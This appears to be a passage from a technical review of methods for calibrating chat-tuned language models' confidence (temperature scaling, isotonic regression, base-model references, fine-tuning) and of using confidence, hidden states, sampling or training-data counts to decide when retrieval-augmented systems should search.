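The simplest repair divides all of a model's logits by one temperature, τ. Developers collect $N$ questions $x_n$ with known answers $y_n$ and choose the temperature with the lowest average penalty on the right answers:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau>0}\;-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\tau)$$

Some developers minimize ECE directly instead. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 was a repair of this kind.

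Repairing a chat-tuned model's confidence works fairly well on multiple-choice questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained with DPO or RLHF. ECE fell by 42% to 60% on new questions from the datasets used for fitting, and by 12% to 74% on ARC-Challenge, which they hadn't used for fitting.

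Confidence is harder to repair in free-text answers. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature on general instruction data and scored free-text answers by their average token probability. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.065 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but only from 0.221 to 0.187 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.272 to 0.269 for a Qwen chat model. Few of the tokens in a sentence carry the answer, so a temperature that suits the whole text can leave those tokens overconfident.

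### A temperature for each token

Adaptive temperature scaling, a method for repairing the model's confidence, adds a small layer that uses the model's internal state at each position to set a temperature for that position. If the model's top choice matches the next token in the training data, the loss favours a high probability for that token. Otherwise, it favours equal probabilities for all tokens. The layer therefore learns to flatten the distribution where the model tends to be wrong.

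On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.069 for the smaller Llama model but only to 0.254 for Qwen. On MMLU, the smaller Llama's ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.125, while using a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270.

Tokens at the same position keep their order, but two positions or two answers can swap places in the confidence ranking. This could help a trigger like FLARE, because the layer could lower confidence in doubtful names more than in connecting words. It could also make the ranking worse. With the larger Llama on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061, yet the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Better calibration alone would have lowered the Brier score, so the confidence scores probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The single temperature had nearly the same ECE and a better Brier score, 0.185. The researchers didn't measure AUROC, which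 would have tested that separation directly.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that score, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower value. It adjusts the final score rather than the logits, so it works on any kind of confidence, including a percentage the model states in words.

Suppose four equal groups of answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are right 20%, 50%, 40% and 70% of the time. The middle two accuracies are out of order, so the method averages them, and the corrected scores are 0.20, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70. This doesn't reverse the ranking of any two answers, but a threshold can no longer separate the answers that scored 0.7 from those that scored 0.8.

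The method needs labeled answers, and with enough of them it can be very accurate. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) fitted it to the stated confidence of three recent models using 4,910 questions. On new questions from the same datasets, ECE fell from 0.255–0.442 to 0.020–0.025, as long as the models answered without documents.

### The base model as a reference

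Labeled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's confidence as the calibration target instead. The obvious way to do this is to choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of unlabeled questions.

That version makes the tuned model underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different answers. When they do, the base model's confidence refers to its own answer, which is usually less accurate than the tuned model's. Suppose the tuned model answers "yes" to a yes/no question and the base model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3. No temperature can bring the tuned model's top answer below 0.5, so fitting to this question alone would raise the temperature without limit.

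Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting the temperature with labels gave 0.097, but only a small set of labeled questions was available for each of the 57 subjects. The reference model can come from another developer, so the method can be used with models whose base version is secret. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference lowered GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

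Luo and colleagues also found that answers above any confidence threshold were more accurate after the correction. This doesn't show that the ranking improved, because lowering an overconfident model's scores lets fewer answers past the same threshold. A stricter threshold on the original scores would have a similar effect.

DACA leaves out every question on which the models disagree, and these are probably harder than the rest. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-Align, a method that includes them. It takes answer probabilities from every layer of both models and finds the layer where the two models' probabilities diverge most sharply. It then measures how evenly the tuned model's support for its answer is spread over the later layers, and chooses a temperature that brings both this measure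 and the final probabilities closer to the base model's. The internal measure is given more weight when the divergence is sharper. The table gives ECE on MMLU.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

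On all three models, Dual-Align came close to the temperature fitted with labels. But each of the three corrections is a single temperature, and they differ only in how the researchers chose it, so neither unlabeled method can improve the ranking more than ordinary temperature scaling can. Dual-Align also needs access to the inner layers of both models while it fits the temperature, which rules out models like GPT-4o.

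*SupportCal* (2026) uses other base models as well as the tuned model's own, in combinations of up to four. Using only the model's own base version was less effective for some tuned models.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using $-\log p$ of the correct letter, a proper scoring rule, as the loss. The first figure in each cell is the ECE on new questions from the training datasets, and the second is for ARC-Challenge.

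| Model | Before | One temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning worked better than a single temperature for all four models on the familiar datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it was clearly better for two models, about the same for one and worse for Vicuna. Accuracy on the familiar datasets rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. The models' ordinary chat responses don't seem to have gotten much worse, since GPT-4 as a judge preferred the repaired version of two models and the original version of the other two.

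A second version of the training also teaches the models to predict the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on the familiar datasets by 17 to 23 points, but ECE was higher than with the first version for all four models, even though Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the confidence in each bin towards its accuracy. They explain the trade-off with a critical accuracy, the highest that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They argue that below it, training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. How to find this critical accuracy for a given model remains an open question. The trade-off may matter less in practice, because isotonic regression could correct an accurate model's scores after training without changing its answers.

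All of these tests used option letters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) comes closer to a retrieval trigger's task by training models on either PopQA or TriviaQA and testing them on the other.

### Which repairs can improve the ranking?

| Repair | What it needs | Effect on the ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Labeled questions and token probabilities | None with two options, otherwise a side effect that can go either way |
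| A temperature for each token | Instruction data and the model's internal state | Can improve or worsen it |
| Isotonic regression | Labeled answers and any confidence score | Keeps the order but can create ties |
| Base model as reference | Unlabeled questions and a base model | Same as one temperature |
| Fine-tuning | Labeled questions and the model's weights | Can improve or worsen it |

Xiao and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but not AUROC. The best evidence that training can improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones comes from Xie and colleagues, who used supervised tuning to raise Qwen3 4B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.908.

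### Retrieval with a repaired model

Xie and colleagues then used the original and the supervised versions of Qwen3 4B to control retrieval on TriviaQA. The model answers from memory and judges its answer. If the probability of "Yes" is below the threshold, the system adds retrieved documents, and the model answers and judges again. The system keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

The table gives the gain in accuracy over answering from memory. The last column gives the estimated gain from searching for the same share of questions, chosen at random.

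| Model | Threshold | Questions searched | Gain in points | Gain with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Original | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Original | Always search | 100% | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Supervised | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Supervised | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 | 11.4 |
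| Supervised | 0.90 | 83.5% | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Supervised | Always search | 100% | 19.8 | 19.8 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model searched for 57.6% of the questions and got 95% of the gain from searching for all of them. That is much better than most triggers have done on chat-tuned models.

The original model's trigger rate was much harder to control. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the rate by less than six percentage points, because nearly all the model's scores were close to 0 or 1. The same change increased the supervised model's trigger rate from 1.6% to 83.5%.

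At similar trigger rates, the two models' gains were much closer. The supervised model gained 8.3 points from searching for 19.4% of the questions, and the original gained 7.9 points from 21.5%. The original model's confidence was therefore already a good guide to which searches would be useful. A threshold much closer to 1 might have brought it to 58% as well, unless too many of its scores were tied, but the comparison included no threshold above 0.9.

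The supervised model also started from a slightly lower accuracy, 52.5% compared with 54.2%. It reached about 71% with 58% of the searches, while the original model reached about 72% by always searching. Because the training improved both calibration and ranking, the experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration.

### The same answers with corrected scores

Chhikara's experiment isolates the effect of correcting the scores. It ran Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B on 1,852 test questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions also combine several facts.

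For each question, Chhikara arranged passages in a fixed order, alternating those that support the answer with related ones that don't, and divided them into three batches. Each model answered every question four times, first with no passages and then with one, two and three batches in the prompt. Each time, it stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model judged whether the answers were right.

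Chhikara then replayed these stored answers under a fixed rule. If confidence is at least 0.7, the system gives the current answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next batch, which counts as one search. If confidence is still below 0.7 after three searches, the system either abstains or marks the question for escalation. Both count as failures because nobody handles the escalated questions.

One replay used the raw confidence scores and the other used scores corrected by isotonic regression. Both used the same answers and passages, so only the scores could cause a difference. Each cell below gives the raw result first, then the corrected one. The last column gives the accuracy of always searching three times and always answering.

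| Dataset and model | Right among answers given | Questions answered | Right overall | Searches per question | Always three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100.0% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
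| MuSiQue, Mistral | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3 | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

With corrected scores, the answers the system gave were more accurate in all six cases, by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue.

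Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so requiring a corrected score of 0.7 is the same as requiring a higher raw score. In effect, the experiment compares a lenient threshold with a strict one. The strict threshold starts more searches, which usually helped, but it also leaves more questions unanswered at the end.

Mistral on MuSiQue is the extreme case. With raw confidence, the system answered 603 of the 605 questions, nearly always without searching, and got 96 right and 507 wrong. With corrected confidence, it searched almost three times per question but left 561 questions unanswered and answered only 44, getting 20 right and 24 wrong.

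Many of the answers the system withheld were right. After three searches, Mistral had the right answer to 332 of the 605 questions. Even if all 44 answers it gave were among these, it withheld at least 288 right ones. If the system had to answer every question, as FLARE does, overall accuracy would have been at least 51%, compared with 15.9% with raw confidence. The same calculation for GPT-OSS gives at least 54.6%, which is also better than it could have done with raw confidence. The published figures don't show whether Qwen3 would have done better too.

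Whether the corrected scores are an improvement also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With them, Mistral gave 76 fewer right answers on MuSiQue but also 483 fewer wrong ones. Ignoring the resources used for searches, this is a net gain if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.16 times the benefit of a right one. Overall accuracy counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so it doesn't measure the benefit of avoiding wrong answers.

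Correcting the scores didn't make the system good at choosing when to search. On HotpotQA, Mistral got 46.3% right with an average of 2.44 searches, compared with 66.6% when it searched exactly once per question. GPT-OSS scored about the same as it did with one search per question, but used more searches. Only Qwen3 clearly gained, getting 75.9% right with an average of 1.40 searches, compared with 71.1% when it always searched once and 70.4% when it always searched twice.

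Constant searching was hard to outperform because the passages were useful. Averaged over the models, an extra batch of passages changed a wrong answer to a right one in 17.7% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 3.6%. Chhikara acknowledges that these prepared passages may make retrieval look more reliable than it is. The corrected scores estimate whether the current answer is right, but the decision to search also depends on how likely the next passages are to help.

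### Why the correction failed after three searches

Chhikara fitted the correction to answers the models gave without passages, then applied the same correction after every search. The table gives ECE before and after the correction, with both datasets combined.

| Model | No search | One search | Two searches | Three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.442 → 0.025 | 0.274 → 0.181 | 0.273 → 0.167 | 0.154 → 0.230 |
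| GPT-OSS | 0.277 → 0.025 | 0.122 → 0.095 | 0.127 → 0.086 | 0.061 → 0.080 |
| Qwen3 | 0.255 → 0.020 | 0.220 → 0.055 | 0.210 → 0.070 | 0.128 → 0.146 |

After three searches, the corrected scores were worse than the raw ones for all three models. The retrieved passages had made the answers much more accurate, so high confidence was better justified than when Chhikara fitted the correction.

For example, after three searches Mistral stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 2,293 of the 2,457 questions. Its confidence on these averaged 0.93, which was 0.14 too high because only 79% of the answers were right. The correction was based on how often such confident answers had been right without passages, so it lowered the average to 0.56, which was 0.23 too low.

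On HotpotQA, Mistral's answers after three searches were correct for 83.0% of the questions, but it gave answers to only 55.7%, so it withheld correct answers to at least 27%. On MuSiQue, only 55% of its answers were correct after three searches, so even accurate confidence scores would have left many below 0.7.

The correction was also fitted on both datasets together, with about three-quarters of the questions coming from HotpotQA. That may be why a corrected score of 0.7 didn't guarantee 70% accuracy on MuSiQue, where only 45.5% of Mistral's answers and 59.5% of Qwen3's were right. Chhikara recommends corrections that account for how many searches have already been done. Fitting them would require labeled answers from each stage.

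### What documents do to confidence

Better passages made high confidence more accurate in Chhikara's experiment, but poor passages can raise confidence without improving the answer. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) tested this on medical questions, using the probabilities models gave to the answer options. When Phi-3.5 answered wrongly, its top option had an average probability of 0.51 without documents and at least 0.80 with three irrelevant ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this average stayed at about 0.38. A confidence threshold tuned without documents might therefore still work after a search for one model but not for another.

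Stated confidence has a similar problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four chat-tuned and reasoning models three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. Average ECE over four datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, and average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and the search method. A trigger that used this confidence to decide whether to search again would do only moderately better than chance.

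To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence and lowered AUROC by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence about the same, although conflicting sources should have made the models less sure. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), misleading passages made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandon answers they had known and become more confident, even when only some of the retrieved text was misleading.

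Xie and colleagues' rule keeps the more confident of two answers, one written from memory and one written with documents. If documents raise confidence regardless of their quality, the rule will favor the answer written with documents even when the answer from memory was right. A trigger that rechecks confidence after each search may also stop too early if a bad passage has raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

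In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model reads reliable documents. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the documents support it, rise when they contradict it and hardly change when they are irrelevant. If the answer changes, uncertainty should fall when a wrong answer becomes right and rise when a right answer becomes wrong. The existing measures they tested, some based on token probabilities and others on repeated sampling, satisfied only two rules and broke the other three in most cases.

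Some repairs use the retrieved documents. Soudani and colleagues adjust the uncertainty score according to how the documents relate to the answer. This adds information that the original score lacks, so it can change the ranking. The adjustment improved AUROC overall. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges whether each passage is useful, then answers and states its confidence. They report that ECE improved by 10.9% on the kind of data used for training and by 8.0% on other data.

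Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that adding a document made a Llama 3.1 8B model more accurate on Natural Questions but also more overconfident. So they replaced the model's own confidence with a separate predictor, which reads the query and one document and estimates how likely the document is to lead to a right answer. They generated its training data by retrieving 20 documents per query and checking how often a simulated user reached the right answer with each. The predictor can choose between documents and could flag a failed search, but it can't decide whether the first search is worth running because it has to read a document first.

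## Which other signals can decide when to search?

Several signals don't rely on token probabilities, which chat tuning distorts. With one model family, a trigger based on how often names occur in the training data beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 points. Models trained to signal doubt have done better than always searching, with about half the searches, though part of the gain came from better answers rather than better search decisions. Agreement among repeated samples and the confidence a model states without being trained to do so are weaker guides, especially for errors the model makes consistently. In many current agents, the model decides when to call a search tool, and the evidence is mixed on whether it does so when it lacks knowledge.

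### Classifiers on hidden states

As a model processes a question, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A small classifier can use these vectors to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Post-training changes hidden states too, but developers train the classifier on labeled examples from the tuned model, so the model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

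Cheng and colleagues, who found FLARE close to guessing on Llama 2 chat models, trained four such classifiers on the same models. Each reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the user's message. The system asks four questions in order:

1. Does the user want a search? If so, search.
2. Does the request need facts? If not, answer directly.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, search.
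4. Does the model know the answer? If not, search.

The model already computes these hidden states, so the classifiers add almost no computation, and the system can decide whether to search before the model generates any text. The third question also covers facts that have changed since training, which a confidence trigger can't detect.

On balanced tests of 8,000 examples each, the classifiers were about 92% accurate on the user's wishes, 91% on the need for facts and 87% on changing answers. They were less accurate at judging whether the model knew the answer, at 72.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 73.8% for the larger one.

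A separate classifier that read only the text of the question got 70.3% and 68.7% on that last test. The hidden states may therefore have mostly revealed which kinds of question the model finds hard. The classifier for changing answers may also have learned a shortcut, because its training examples of changing facts came from one dataset and its examples of stable facts from another.

Other methods need no labeled examples. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a score that estimates, before the model generates any tokens, whether it can answer. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than several methods that score finished answers, and was much faster. All these methods require access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give to outside developers.

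Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SeaKR*, combined hidden states with repeated sampling. Their system has Llama 2 7B Chat write the next step of its reasoning 20 times and takes a middle-layer hidden state from the end of each version. It then measures how much the 20 vectors differ, using the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, this would be

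$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. (The real score includes a small correction.) The system searches when the score exceeds a threshold.

On HotpotQA, SeaKR got 27.9% exact matches, compared with 23.7% for DRAGIN and 21.4% for searching at every reasoning step. On TriviaQA, where each method could search only once, SeaKR beat DRAGIN by just 0.4 points. SeaKR also uses the score to choose among retrieved documents, and Yao and colleagues found that this and similar choices made after the search helped more than deciding when to search.

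When Min and colleagues ran SeaKR on newer models, it needed 9 to 14 model calls per question. On HotpotQA, it beat a single search by 10.8 points with Llama 3 8B but did worse than a single search with Qwen2.5 32B and all three OLMo-2 models.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Sampling can also work without access to hidden states. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

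$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times which university Joe Biden attended, and it answers Delaware seven times and Pennsylvania three times. The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, regardless of how the model words each answer. If it answers Pennsylvania all ten times, the entropy is zero and the system won't search.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning removes the false alarms that FLARE raises when the model is unsure only about wording. But if chat tuning concentrates too much probability on one answer, the model will repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, leaving no disagreement to measure.

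Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a chat-tuned model. Grouping the answers by overlapping word pairs put all ten in one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping them with a model that compares meaning did so for 79%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the first figure only from 40% to 38%.

The loss of variety depended on the training. With Qwen3 14B, all ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions before chat tuning and 28.5% after. In a series of models built on Mistral 7B, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. These comparisons group answers by word overlap, so a base model that words one answer in ten ways counts as varied, which probably exaggerates the effect of tuning.

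A semantic entropy of zero is harmless if the repeated answer is right, so we need the AUROC over all the questions to know how much the zeros weaken the trigger. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, Liu measured an AUROC of about 0.51 for semantic entropy, which is close to chance. But token entropy reached only 0.52 on the full set, so the problem isn't specific to sampling.

TruthfulQA is also an especially hard test because its questions are built around misconceptions that models learn from people. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58 on these questions, while classifiers on hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. Hidden states can therefore help identify errors the model makes consistently, at least when the classifier is trained on labeled examples.

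Sampling works better on ordinary factual questions. Cox and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 for chat-tuned Llama 2 on TriviaQA with twelve samples. *ConfQA* (2025) asked models each question 20 times and found that the share of matching answers was close to the models' accuracy on CRAG, a set of factual questions from five domains. So tuned models often keep enough variety in their answers for the method to work, but generating 20 answers per question can easily take more compute than the search it might save.

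Reasoning before answering can make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent from sample to sample. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

One remedy is to compare answers across languages, across models, or both, as *Rowen* (2024) does. The combined version scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, compared with 68.5% for a method that decides when to search based on the question's complexity. Comparing models can reveal an error that one model always repeats, unless the other model shares it. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains a model to vary its answers more, so that more of its errors show up as disagreement.

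### Confidence stated in words

Asking the model how confident it is takes much less computation. It also works when a company's interface returns only text, which seems to be common. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) got no usable token log probabilities for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. They reached all three through a gateway that passes requests on to several companies, so the companies' own interfaces may offer more. Min and colleagues could run FLARE on GPT-4.1 but not on GPT-5-chat, because of limits in the interface.

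Chat tuning may harm stated confidence less than it harms token probabilities, because the model writes its stated confidence as part of the answer, and that number needn't match the probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives their results on TriviaQA. AUC is their measure of how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, and higher is better.

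| Model | ECE, samples | ECE, stated | AUC, samples | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for all five models, but its AUC was lower for three of them. A trigger with a tuned threshold depends mostly on ranking, which AUC measures, so these results were less encouraging for retrieval than for calibration.

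Calibration was worse on harder questions in later tests. When Llama 3.1 70B stated a confidence of 80% on CRAG, it was right only 33% of the time, according to *ConfQA*. The three models in Chhikara's study were also badly calibrated before correction.

Sah and colleagues tested stated confidence as a search trigger in three models, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. GPT-5.5 had an average stated confidence of 0.85 but gave an exact match for only 36% of the questions. For the three models together, low confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 for predicting whether a search would improve the answer, which is only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

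The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each model using a separate set of questions. The threshold was 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so anything less than complete confidence started a search. Averaged over models and datasets, the trigger scored 0.483 on a word-overlap measure, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. It retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens, because the model had to answer once before the system could decide whether to search.

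The trigger's choices about when to search probably explain little of its lead over constant searching. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched for every GPT-5.5 question, so the two methods should have been equivalent, but it scored 0.015 higher. On Natural Questions, it skipped the search for 1.2% of GPT-5.5's questions, which could raise the average score by at most 0.012, but the score was 0.034 higher. Differences between runs must explain much of these gaps. With GPT-5.5, the trigger's average lead across the six datasets was 0.016, the same as its overall lead.

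### Training a model to signal doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to report doubt in two ways. One model states its confidence after answering. If it states a confidence $s$, it earns $2s-s^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p(2s-s^2)-(1-p)s^2=2ps-s^2$$

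which is highest at $s=p$. Unlike a plain reward for being right, this one gives the model a reason to state its true chance. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

The other model writes a special marker during its reasoning whenever it is uncertain. It earns 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the model averages $7p-2$ points without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker scores higher when $p$ is below about 0.57. After the marker appears, a small classifier on the hidden states decides whether to search.

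The trained system searched after 88.2% of its wrong answers (576 of 653), compared with 15.1% for the untrained one (128 of 848). The share of searches that followed a wrong answer also rose, from 53.5% to 83.2%. If all these figures describe the same questions, the trained system searched about 690 times and the untrained one about 240 times. Each would have searched needlessly after only about 110 to 120 right answers, so almost all the extra searches would have followed wrong answers.

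However, a classifier on the untrained model's hidden states did nearly as well. In a separate comparison, it flagged 86% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones, while the trained system flagged 88% and roughly a quarter. The untrained model's hidden states seem to have already contained much of this information, but its output rarely reflected it when the model was prompted to use the marker.

Guo and colleagues then tested both methods on 500 questions from each of five datasets, allowing their own systems at most one search per question.

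| Method | Exact matches | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Marker, untrained | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Stated confidence, trained | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Marker, trained | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Stated confidence did slightly better overall and led to fewer searches on every dataset. (The paper's results for the five datasets actually average 43.6%, so one of its figures must be wrong.) The marker did better on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. It also appears before the model reaches an answer, so a system could use it to trigger a search during the reasoning.

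Training also improved the answers themselves, so better search decisions can explain at most part of the gain over constant searching. In an earlier test on six datasets, marker training raised accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%. It also raised the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form from 58.9% to 99.9%. A fairer test of the trigger would also run the trained models with no searches, constant searches and searches for randomly chosen questions.

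*ConfQA* uses supervised tuning instead. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B simple questions about people, places and works. They trained it on 3,000 examples to give the right answer to questions it had got right and to say "I am unsure about the answer" to those it had got wrong. The training prompts also told it to answer only if it was confident.

With this instruction, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 25.7% to 4.4%, but right answers also fell, from 58.7% to 39.4%. On SimpleQA, which has more obscure questions, the model answered only 7%. Losing right answers is less serious when a search follows, since the documents may supply them, but each lost answer adds a search the model didn't need.

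To save time, the full system starts searching while the model answers. It stops the search early unless the model's output indicates uncertainty or the question concerns facts that change over time. On CRAG, this was about as accurate as always searching and more than 600 milliseconds faster. The researchers report over 30% fewer unnecessary retrievals.

### Counts from the training data

Min and colleagues' method, QuCo-RAG, counts names in the pre-training text to estimate what the model could have learned. It doesn't use any sign of doubt from the model, and chat tuning can't change the counts.

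The system first finds the names in the question. If they occur fewer than 1,000 times on average, it searches before the model starts writing. After each sentence, a small model extracts claims as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Xawery Żuławski", "mother" and "Anna Żuławski". If the subject and object never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, the system searches for the subject and relation and has the model rewrite the sentence.

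That claim comes from the question about the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*, on which FLARE and DRAGIN both failed. QuCo-RAG searched at the start because the film's title was rare, and found the right director. The model then invented the mother's name. QuCo-RAG detected the error from the counts, left the invented name out of its next query, "Xawery Żuławski mother", and found the right name, Małgorzata Braunek.

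The main tests used OLMo-2 because its training data are public. The table gives exact-match scores for QuCo-RAG and for the best of the seven other methods in each case.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best other | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best other | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

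Better queries probably account for part of these gains, but one comparison isolates the effect of the trigger fairly well. Min and colleagues tested the 7B model on 2WikiMultihopQA using only the check on names in the question. It searched for about 76% of the questions and scored 27.6. Searching with the same query for every question scored 23.7, and never searching scored 20.1. Searching for a random selection of questions should score between 20.1 and 23.7, so rare names were a good guide to when searching would help.

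The counts also worked for models whose training data are secret, presumably because large collections of web text overlap. With counts from OLMo-2's training data, GPT-5-chat scored 8.7 points higher than with the best other method on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.5 points higher on HotpotQA.

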